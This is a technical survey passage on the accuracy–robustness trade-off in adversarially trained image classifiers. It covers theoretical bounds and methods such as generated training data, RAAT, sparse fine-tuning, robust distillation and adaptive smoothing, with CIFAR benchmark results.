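Suppose an input has 10,000 values, each with a mean of 1 or $-1$ and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use the values of one labelled example as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels across all the values, so the classifier labels more than 99.9% of new inputs correctly.

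The noise does not cancel under attack. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $\epsilon = 0.5$ lowers the margin by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise roughly quadruples this sum, so robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging 25 examples instead removes most of the noise from the weights and raises robust accuracy to almost 100%. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method needs more examples to be robust, and that the number needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values.

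This explains why robust accuracy is low when data is limited, but it does not directly explain why clean accuracy falls. Raghunathan and colleagues addressed that question in 2019 and 2020 with problems in which training on altered inputs raises the clean error, even though every label is correct and a perfect solution exists.

A small regression problem shows how this can happen. The correct output is $a - b$, and a third input value, $c$, is irrelevant. In the training data only $a$ varies, so the fit with the smallest weights is simply $a$. If $b$ has a variance of 1 in the test data, the mean squared error is 1. Now add an altered example in which $a$, $b$ and $c$ all rise by one. The correct output does not change, and the program has to learn this. The fit with the smallest weights is now

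$$a - \tfrac{1}{2}b - \tfrac{1}{2}c$$

which splits the correction between $b$ and $c$. If $c$ has a variance of 9 in the test data, the error rises from 1 to 2.5. The program learned something true about the altered inputs and became worse on ordinary ones. With training data in which $b$ and $c$ also vary, it would find the exact solution and the conflict would disappear.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, probably because the attacked images worked as useful extra data. As they added images, the benefit faded and then turned into a loss. This trend does not support the idea that a shortage of data fully explains the loss, because the loss should then shrink as training sets grow. Their curves end at the full size of each dataset, however, so the loss might still shrink with far more data.

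The large gap between training and test accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured does not show whether the data contain a conflict between accuracy and robustness. A big network can memorise its training images even when no robust rule exists for new ones, so such a gap could appear with or without a conflict.

### When robust accuracy falls too

Clarysse and colleagues (2023) describe cases where adversarial training on few examples lowers even robust accuracy. This can happen when the attack weakens the part of the input that indicates the class.

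Suppose each input has one informative value, 4 for one class and $-4$ for the other, and 2,500 noise values with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can change the informative value by up to 2 but cannot change the noise. A linear classifier with the widest margin on 100 training examples uses the informative value, but it also uses chance patterns in the noise because they help separate those examples.

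Adversarial training halves the informative value from 4 to 2 in every training example. The noise is as large as before, so the classifier relies on it relatively more. The approximate results are:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 95% |
| Adversarial | 95% | 79% |

In this example, adversarial training lowers both clean and robust accuracy, even though the classifier trains against the same attack used in the test. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, PGD training usually raises accuracy under PGD from almost zero to about half. Still, the example shows that adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy when the dataset is small and the attack targets the informative part of the input, which is a reason to compare robust accuracy with that of an ordinarily trained classifier.

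### Training images close to a class boundary

Some of the loss in clean accuracy may bring no gain in robustness. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255 and picked out the training images that the network classified correctly but could be made to mislabel with a change of less than 0.8/255. They then weakened the attack on these images only, either to 0.8/255 or to zero.

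Weakening the attack on training images close to the decision boundary hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitably weak attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images instead sharply reduced robust accuracy. A possible explanation is that attacking images so close to the boundary at full strength teaches the network no pattern that carries over to new images and only makes the boundary more complicated.

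In the Tsipras model, a classifier with the best possible trade-off can gain clean accuracy only by losing robust accuracy. If Wang and colleagues are right, PGD-trained networks fall short of that trade-off, so the measured loss of clean accuracy overstates any conflict between the two goals in the data. Their result comes from one network design and one dataset, and earlier methods differ in how they treat images near the boundary. Some give these images more weight in training, while others give them less weight or a weaker attack.

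### How far the best robust boundary moves

Morris and colleagues ask how much accuracy a classifier would lose by being robust if neither the data nor the model were a limit. They consider two classes and allow any division of the input space as a classifier. They compare the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error, with the classifier that has the lowest possible robust error at radius $\epsilon$.

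The quantity they bound is geometric. Within a bounded region, they take the largest distance from any point assigned to a class by one classifier to the nearest point assigned to that class by the other (the Hausdorff distance). They prove that it is at most

- $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if the Bayes boundary may have corners but no sharper irregularities, and
- $C\epsilon$ if the boundary is smooth in a sense that depends on the norm.

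The constant $C$ depends on the data and the norm but not on $\epsilon$. The proof assumes that the density of each class varies continuously, that the data cover the region without gaps, and that the difference between the two densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. This last condition rules out long stretches where the classes are almost equally likely, in which the boundary could move far with little loss of clean accuracy.

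In a one-dimensional example, class A has mean $-1$ and standard deviation 0.5, class B has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and both are equally common. The single cut-off with the lowest clean error is at $-0.17$. The most robust cut-off is 0.02 further to the right for $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 0.29 further for $\epsilon = 0.5$. The shift is roughly proportional to $\epsilon$, but the loss of clean accuracy grows faster, from about 0.01 to 1.6 percentage points. Small shifts hardly change the clean error because it is at its minimum at the original cut-off.

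The bound of Tsipras and colleagues covers all classifiers, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a statement about linear classifiers when they contrast their own result with earlier work on simple models. The two results are compatible for other reasons. The Tsipras bound applies only when $\epsilon$ is at least $2\eta$, whereas the Morris result mainly concerns what happens as $\epsilon$ becomes small for fixed data. The strong feature in the Tsipras model also takes only two values, so the model has no continuous density and does not meet the assumptions of the Morris theorem.

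The theorem does not determine how much clean accuracy is lost on images, because it bounds how far the decision boundary moves, not how many images lie between its old and new positions. In the smooth case, the bound's constant also typically grows in proportion to the number of input values. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input values, and multiplying that by the radius of 0.031 gives about 95, while any two valid images are at most 1 apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance. Unless the remaining factor is very small, the bound is uninformative at this radius.

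Morris and colleagues extend the theorem to finite training sets, but their version requires an enormous number of examples. For boundaries with corners, the number grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-3d/2}$, where $d$ here is the number of input values. At CIFAR-10's size and radius, it has almost 7,000 digits, ignoring constants. This version also assumes that training exactly minimizes the robust error, which PGD training of a network does not guarantee. The theorem therefore shows that robustness need not lower clean accuracy much when $\epsilon$ is small and the classes have well-behaved densities, but it doesn't show how much of the 7.9 points that Mądry and colleagues lost was avoidable.

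### Uneven losses across classes

An average loss of a few points can hide a much larger loss in one class. In the one-dimensional example with $\epsilon = 0.5$, moving the cut-off to its most robust position has these effects on clean accuracy:

| | Most accurate cut-off | Most robust cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Class A (narrow) | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| Class B (wide) | 87.9% | 81.1% |
| Average | 91.5% | 89.9% |

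Accuracy falls only on class B, which was already the harder class, and rises on class A. Class A's inputs are clustered near the cut-off, so an attacker can push many of them across it. Moving the cut-off away from them protects more inputs in class A than it exposes in class B, where the inputs are more spread out.

*A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes one study that found uneven accuracy and robustness across classes in adversarially trained models, and another that found adversarial training tends to introduce severe disparities between groups of data. The survey also reports that adjusting the loss weights during training to favour the weaker classes lowered overall performance.

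Yang and colleagues point out that a network can fail on almost every example of a rare class without a visible effect on its average accuracy. A road sign network, for example, could lose one point of average accuracy because it now misses most examples of one uncommon sign. Developers should therefore compare clean and robust accuracy for each class before and after adversarial training.

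## Reducing the loss of accuracy

Changing the mixing weight or $\beta$ raises one accuracy and lowers the other. A remedy improves the trade-off only if it raises at least one accuracy without lowering the other. Larger networks and extra training images improve it substantially. Most changes to the training method gain at most a point or two, and some only exchange one accuracy for the other.

### Larger networks

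When Mądry and colleagues replaced their simple CIFAR-10 network with a wider one, clean accuracy after PGD training rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, and accuracy under PGD rose from 43.7% to 45.8%. The two gains are closer in newer results. Wang and colleagues used PGD to train a ResNet-18 and a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers, each ten times the usual width. The WRN-28-10 was more accurate both on clean images (87.5% against 82.9%) and under AutoAttack (51.0% against 46.7%).

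Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for training images that small networks cannot learn to classify correctly under attack. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds for each, and kept each network's most robust checkpoint. They called a training image unlearnable for a design if all 60 of its networks mislabelled the image under a 10-step PGD attack.

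| Network design | Unlearnable images out of 50,000 |
|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 |

Larger networks leave far fewer images unlearnable, so the images are not corrupt. Lee and Chung infer that small networks cannot represent the features needed to learn these images. Memorisation may explain part of the decline in unlearnable images, though, because a large network can fit a difficult training image without learning anything that helps on new ones.

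The larger network requires more computation. Every attack step in training has to run through it, so the multi-step attack multiplies the extra work, and the finished classifier is also slower.

### More training images

Robust training needs more examples than ordinary training, but the extra ones do not need human labels. In the earlier two-class problem with 10,000 noisy values per input, one labelled example was enough for high clean accuracy, while high robust accuracy took about 25. A classifier built from the first example can label the other 24 almost without error. Averaging the examples then raises robust accuracy to nearly 100%, while clean accuracy has almost no room to improve. Extra data can therefore help robust training much more than ordinary training.

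Theorems that Wang and colleagues restate make the comparison exact for this kind of problem. With $d$ input values and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $\epsilon$, every learning method has a robust error close to one half if it has fewer labelled examples than a constant times

$$\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

One labelled example and a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. Unlabelled examples are therefore as useful as labelled ones here, up to a logarithmic factor.

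Carmon and colleagues applied the idea to photographs in 2019. They used an ordinary classifier to label a large collection of extra images, then ran robust training on these and the original images. Later work replaced the extra photographs with images from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures resembling their training data. The table combines the PGD result of Wang and colleagues with scores that Lee and Chung list for published CIFAR-10 networks.

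| Extra training images | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PGD training) | WRN-28-10 | 87.5% | 51.0% |
| Unlabelled photographs (Carmon, 2019) | WRN-28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Generated (Gowal, 2021) | ResNet-18 type | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| Generated (Gowal, 2021) | WRN-28-10 | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| Generated (Gowal, 2021) | WRN-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Generated, better diffusion model (Wang, 2023) | WRN-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
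| Generated (Bartoldson, 2024) | WRN-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

On the WRN-28-10, Gowal and colleagues' generated images are associated with 12.4 points more robust accuracy and no change in clean accuracy. A ResNet-18-sized network trained with them is more robust than a WRN-28-10 trained without them. The quality of the images also matters. Between 2021 and 2023, clean accuracy on the WRN-70-16 rose by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 4.6. The training runs also differ in loss and length, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

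On harder datasets, models trained with generated images have much higher clean and robust accuracy than models trained without them. On CIFAR-100, a WRN-28-10 trained on the 2023 images reached 72.6% clean accuracy and 38.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 60.0% and 27.3% for PGD training without extra images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures are 65.2% and 31.3% with generated images, and 47.8% and 20.0% without.

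Bartoldson and colleagues trained the last network in the table while studying scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. Their formulas predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, no matter how much computation was used. In a small experiment, they showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer matched their original labels. If that is right, the usual limit of 8/255 is slightly too large, though this would explain only a small part of the errors of an ordinary PGD-trained network.

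In May 2026 Lee and Chung still described this network as the state of the art in robustness, and it leads the 19 CIFAR-10 models they list. Its robust accuracy is about 16 points below the predicted ceiling. Its clean accuracy is 93.7%, which is much closer to that of ordinary classifiers than the 87.3% Mądry and colleagues' network achieved.

Researchers who compare training methods usually exclude extra data because it hides the differences between the methods, but a developer has no reason to exclude it. The extra work is mainly generating or collecting the images and training long enough to use them.

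### Robust Alignment

Wang and colleagues had found that weakening the attack on training images near a class boundary hardly changes robustness and can improve clean accuracy. Their method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), builds on this result. They argue that ordinary adversarial training forces a network to treat an image and all its attacked versions as the same thing, although only the label has to stay the same. Their ideal is a network whose internal signals $h$ change in proportion to the attack's change $\Delta$:

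$$h(x+\mu\Delta) - h(x) = \mu\,\big[h(x+\Delta) - h(x)\big], \qquad 0 \le \mu \le 1$$

Half of the change should move the signals half as far, at every layer. The equation serves as a guide, and the training procedure only approximates it:

1. Attack the image with a tenth of the usual radius, 0.8/255. If this already causes an error, train on the weakly attacked image.
2. Otherwise, train on the image attacked at the full 8/255.
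3. Make two randomly cropped or flipped copies of the image, attack both, and blend the attacked copies pixel by pixel in random proportions.
4. If the network labels the original image correctly, penalise the difference between its prediction for the blend and the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies.

Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one unattacked copy and 0.7 on the other, and the blend uses equal proportions. The target probability of "cat" for the blended attacked image is then 0.8. If the network predicts only 0.5 for that image, the penalty pulls the prediction and the target together. The target is softer than the label "cat", which corresponds to a probability of 1.

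| Training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.9% | 50.3% | 46.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 51.9% | 47.6% |
| Cons-AT | 83.4% | 51.7% | 47.7% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 53.5% | 47.9% |
| RAAT++ | 79.7% | 53.9% | 47.5% |

RAAT improves accuracy over PGD training by 0.8 points on clean images and 1.2 points under AutoAttack. Its gain under PGD is 3.2 points, so more than half of the apparent improvement in robustness disappears under AutoAttack, the stronger test. Its lead over Cons-AT, an earlier method that also compares two altered copies of each image, is 0.3 points on clean images and 0.2 under AutoAttack. Both differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

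RAAT++ replaces the basic loss with the one from MART. It does slightly better than RAAT under PGD but worse on clean images and under AutoAttack. The paper's headline improvements use the better of the two variants for each measure, so no single network achieves all of them.

RAAT's advantage over PGD training also varies with the network and the data. On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10, RAAT left clean accuracy unchanged and raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.8 points. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy by 2.0 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.6.

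Adding RAAT to a stronger baseline is a fairer test of its benefit. Wang and colleagues built it into ReBAT, a method that also averages the network's weights during training. On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 82.1% to 82.8% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%. For these small gains, RAAT has to attack two copies of every image in addition to running the weak attack. Some competing methods had higher clean accuracy, up to 84.1% among networks with nearly 50% robust accuracy.

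The experiments support RAAT better than the theory does. One theorem relies on fresh unlabelled images, while RAAT uses altered copies of existing images. The other describes the penalty as the attack's radius shrinks towards zero, not at 8/255. In one experiment, the weaker attack and the blending penalty each improved both accuracies when used alone.

### Training only some of the weights

Developers increasingly start from a large network that someone else has trained on ordinary images. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) asked how many of its parameters adversarial training needs to change. During adversarial training of ViT-B, an image transformer with 85 million parameters, 5% of the parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size. Setting those parameters to zero in the trained network reduced accuracy under PGD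 from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% reduced it to 39.5%.

Their method, sparse adversarial fine-tuning (SAFT), works in three steps:

1. Run one epoch of adversarial training and add up the absolute gradient of each weight.
2. Select the 5% of weights with the largest totals, searching only the main weight matrices of a transformer.
3. Train those weights against PGD and keep all the others at their original values.

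The main competing method is LoRA, which also freezes the original weights but adds a small trainable correction to each chosen weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, which limits the directions in which the network can change. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network and data | All weights | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% / 41.2% | 79.5% / 38.6% | 82.6% / 41.6% |
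| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.1% / 40.5% | 75.6% / 35.0% | 78.1% / 38.5% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 72.0% / 35.9% | 67.3% / 29.9% | 67.4% / 33.2% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 64.1% / 22.6% | 60.8% / 19.8% | 62.6% / 21.8% |
| ViT-B, Tiny-ImageNet | 58.8% / 14.9% | 55.5% / 4.9% | 54.4% / 14.3% |

SAFT is clearly better than LoRA, especially in robust accuracy. Compared with training all the weights, SAFT improves neither clean nor robust accuracy in four of the five rows. In the first row, it gains 0.5 points of robust accuracy but loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy. The paper reports a remaining robustness gap of about one point on ViT-S and Swin-B, but its results show gaps of 1.1 to 2.7 points, depending on the attack.

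ViT-B had 96.3% clean accuracy before adversarial training. It lost 13.7 points with SAFT, compared with 11.2 points when all the weights could change. This undercuts one argument for SAFT, which is that robustness depends on a small set of weights, so freezing the rest should preserve more of the original network's clean accuracy. When combined with TRADES, SAFT had higher clean accuracy than training all the weights (87.0% compared with 86.2%), but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.3 points lower.

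The choice of weights matters. Training the 5% with the largest gradients on clean images gave 54.3% clean accuracy and 25.4% under PGD, compared with 82.6% and 44.4% for SAFT. The important weights also change during training. A new selection made at epoch 10 overlapped with the original by only 56%, so selecting the weights again partway through might help.

SAFT mainly saves memory. On ViT-B it reduced peak memory from 6.55 to 5.58 gibibytes, because it stores optimiser data only for the selected weights. It still computes every gradient, so a training step took as long as before. Developers have good reason to use SAFT instead of LoRA, but little reason to use it if they have enough memory to train all the weights.

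### Learning from a robust teacher

Robust distillation trains a small network, the student, to match the predictions of a larger robust one, the teacher. The attack still targets the student, but the teacher's probabilities replace the correct label. If the teacher gives a blurred image 60% for "cat" and 40% for "dog", that is a less extreme target than the label, which puts 100% on one class. Distillation could therefore give the student some of the benefit of a large network without the extra computation at test time.

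More robust teachers do not always produce more robust students. Lee and Chung compared two teachers on CIFAR-10, averaging results over five distillation methods. They measured each teacher's uncertainty on unlearnable images by the entropy of its predictions. Entropy is 0 when the teacher is completely certain and 2.3 when it gives all ten classes equal probability.

| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
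|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack | 66.1% | 57.7% |
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.06 | 1.88 |
| Student's clean accuracy | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Student's accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Student's loss of robust accuracy late in training | 7.2 points | 0.5 points |

The less robust teacher produced students that were better on both measures. These results are from the end of training, so robust overfitting accounts for part of the difference. Choosing the best checkpoint instead would recover the accuracy lost late in training and cut the gap under PGD from 12.5 points to about 6.

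Lee and Chung explain the failure with a simplified two-layer network. Most training examples contain a robust feature that the student can represent, but a few contain a different one that only the teacher can represent. Every example also contains random noise. Suppose the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 on an example with the second feature. If the teacher gives 0.99, the difference of 0.49 keeps pushing the student to change. The student cannot represent the feature, so it lowers the loss by memorising the noise in that example, and an attacker can then exploit the memorised directions. If the teacher also gives 0.5, the example does not push the student to change.

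An ordinary label acts like a completely confident teacher, so the same mechanism may explain robust overfitting in PGD training. Lee and Chung tested this by giving the unlearnable CIFAR-10 images random labels. The network still learned these images almost perfectly, and its robust accuracy on test images rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. Randomising the labels of the same number of learnable images instead did serious damage. This is strong evidence that late in training the network memorises the unlearnable images and learns nothing from them that helps with new images.

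The proof covers a narrow case in which the student must ignore the missing feature completely and the attack during training can change only the part of the input that carries a feature. The two teachers in the experiment also differ in design and training data, not only in confidence. But across the wider set of published teachers, entropy on the unlearnable images predicted the student's robust accuracy well, while the teacher's own robust accuracy correlated negatively with the student's.

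The result suggests a way to choose a teacher before distillation. The developer uses PGD to train a network like the student, collects the training images that its best checkpoint misclassifies under attack, and prefers teachers that are uncertain on those images. The choice depends on the student's size, because a larger student has fewer unlearnable images and can use a more confident teacher.

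With a suitable teacher, the best of the five methods reached 85.3% clean accuracy and 52.7% under AutoAttack. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 of Wang and colleagues reached 82.9% and 46.7% on the same measures, so distillation can raise both accuracies by several points. However, it requires a teacher that has already been trained, often with more computation.

### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

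The remaining approach leaves training alone and combines two finished classifiers. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, mix the probabilities of an ordinary classifier, $p^{\text{acc}}$, with those of a robust one, $p^{\text{rob}}$:

$$p_i(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_i^{\text{acc}}(x) + \alpha\,p_i^{\text{rob}}(x)$$

The mixture can improve on both because robust classifiers tend to be confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. Take a picture of a cat and $\alpha = 0.8$:

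| Situation | Ordinary classifier, cat / dog | Robust classifier, cat / dog | Mixture, cat / dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, robust classifier wrong | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.36 |
| Attack, robust classifier confident | 0 / 1 | 0.70 / 0.20 | 0.56 / 0.36 |
| Attack, robust classifier unsure | 0 / 1 | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.52 |

In the first row, the ordinary classifier corrects the robust one. In the second, the attack has completely fooled the ordinary classifier, but that classifier has too little weight to change the answer. In the third, the ordinary classifier does change the answer, because the robust classifier favours the correct class by only 0.1.

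An attacker can add at most $1-\alpha$ to the lead of a wrong class through the ordinary classifier. For $\alpha$ of at least one half, the mixture therefore keeps the robust classifier's label if that label leads every other class by at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ under every allowed change. The required lead is 0.25 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 1 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Mixing raw class scores would not give this guarantee, because the scores have no upper limit and a fooled ordinary classifier could outweigh any lead.

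Bai and colleagues also let $\alpha$ vary from image to image. A small additional network, adapted from a detector of adversarial inputs, estimates whether an image has been attacked and raises or lowers $\alpha$ accordingly. They prove that some rule for choosing $\alpha$ would make the mixture correct whenever either classifier is correct, provided the allowed sets of images from different classes do not overlap. The rule in the proof uses the correct label, so the theorem does not show that a network can learn it.

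On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the adaptive mixture reached 85.2% clean accuracy and 38.7% under AutoAttack. Two of the single networks that Lee and Chung list make useful comparisons, both trained on generated images from 2023:

| CIFAR-100 classifier | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 72.6% | 38.8% |
| WRN-70-16 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| Adaptive mixture | 85.2% | 38.7% |

Compared with the smaller network, the mixture has 12.6 points more clean accuracy and practically the same robust accuracy. Compared with the larger one, the WRN-70-16, it has 10.0 points more clean accuracy but 3.9 points less robust accuracy. By the expected-cost rule, the WRN-70-16 is better only when $qr/(1-q)$ exceeds $10.0/3.9$, or about 2.5, where $q$ is the share of attacked inputs and $r$ is the relative harm of an error on one. If all errors do equal harm, attackers would have to alter more than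 72% of inputs for the WRN-70-16 to be better. If errors on attacked inputs are ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 20%.

The mixture runs both classifiers and the mixing network on every image, so it uses more memory and computation than either classifier alone. But a developer can replace either classifier without retraining the other, and can adjust a fixed $\alpha$ after training. Bai and colleagues mention later work that distils an ordinary and a robust classifier into a single new model, which avoids running both but requires a long additional training run.

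A test of such a system has to attack all of it at once. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, an attack aimed at the robust classifier alone hardly affected the ordinary one, because the two have different weaknesses. A tester who attacked only the robust part would therefore overestimate the robustness of the mixture. The mixing network is another target, since lowering $\alpha$ hands the decision to the classifier that is easy to fool. Bai and colleagues used four attacks of increasing strength:

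- PGD with the gradients of both classifiers but not of the mixing network.
- PGD with the gradient of the whole system.
- AutoAttack with the gradient of the whole system.
- AutoAttack with an added attack that tries to lower $\alpha$.

The output must also be in a form that the attacks can use. Most attacks take class scores and convert them to probabilities themselves, and converting probabilities a second time can mask the gradient. The system therefore returns the logarithms of its mixed probabilities.

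A mixing network that passes these tests may still be vulnerable to a new attack. Earlier detectors of adversarial inputs worked against the attacks in their training data but failed against attacks that targeted the classifier and the detector together. A developer can limit the damage by setting a minimum for $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ never falls below 0.8, the mixture keeps the robust classifier's label whenever that label leads by at least 0.25 under all allowed changes, whatever the mixing network outputs. Attacks can only estimate that lead for a PGD-trained classifier, so a proof requires a robust classifier with a certificate.
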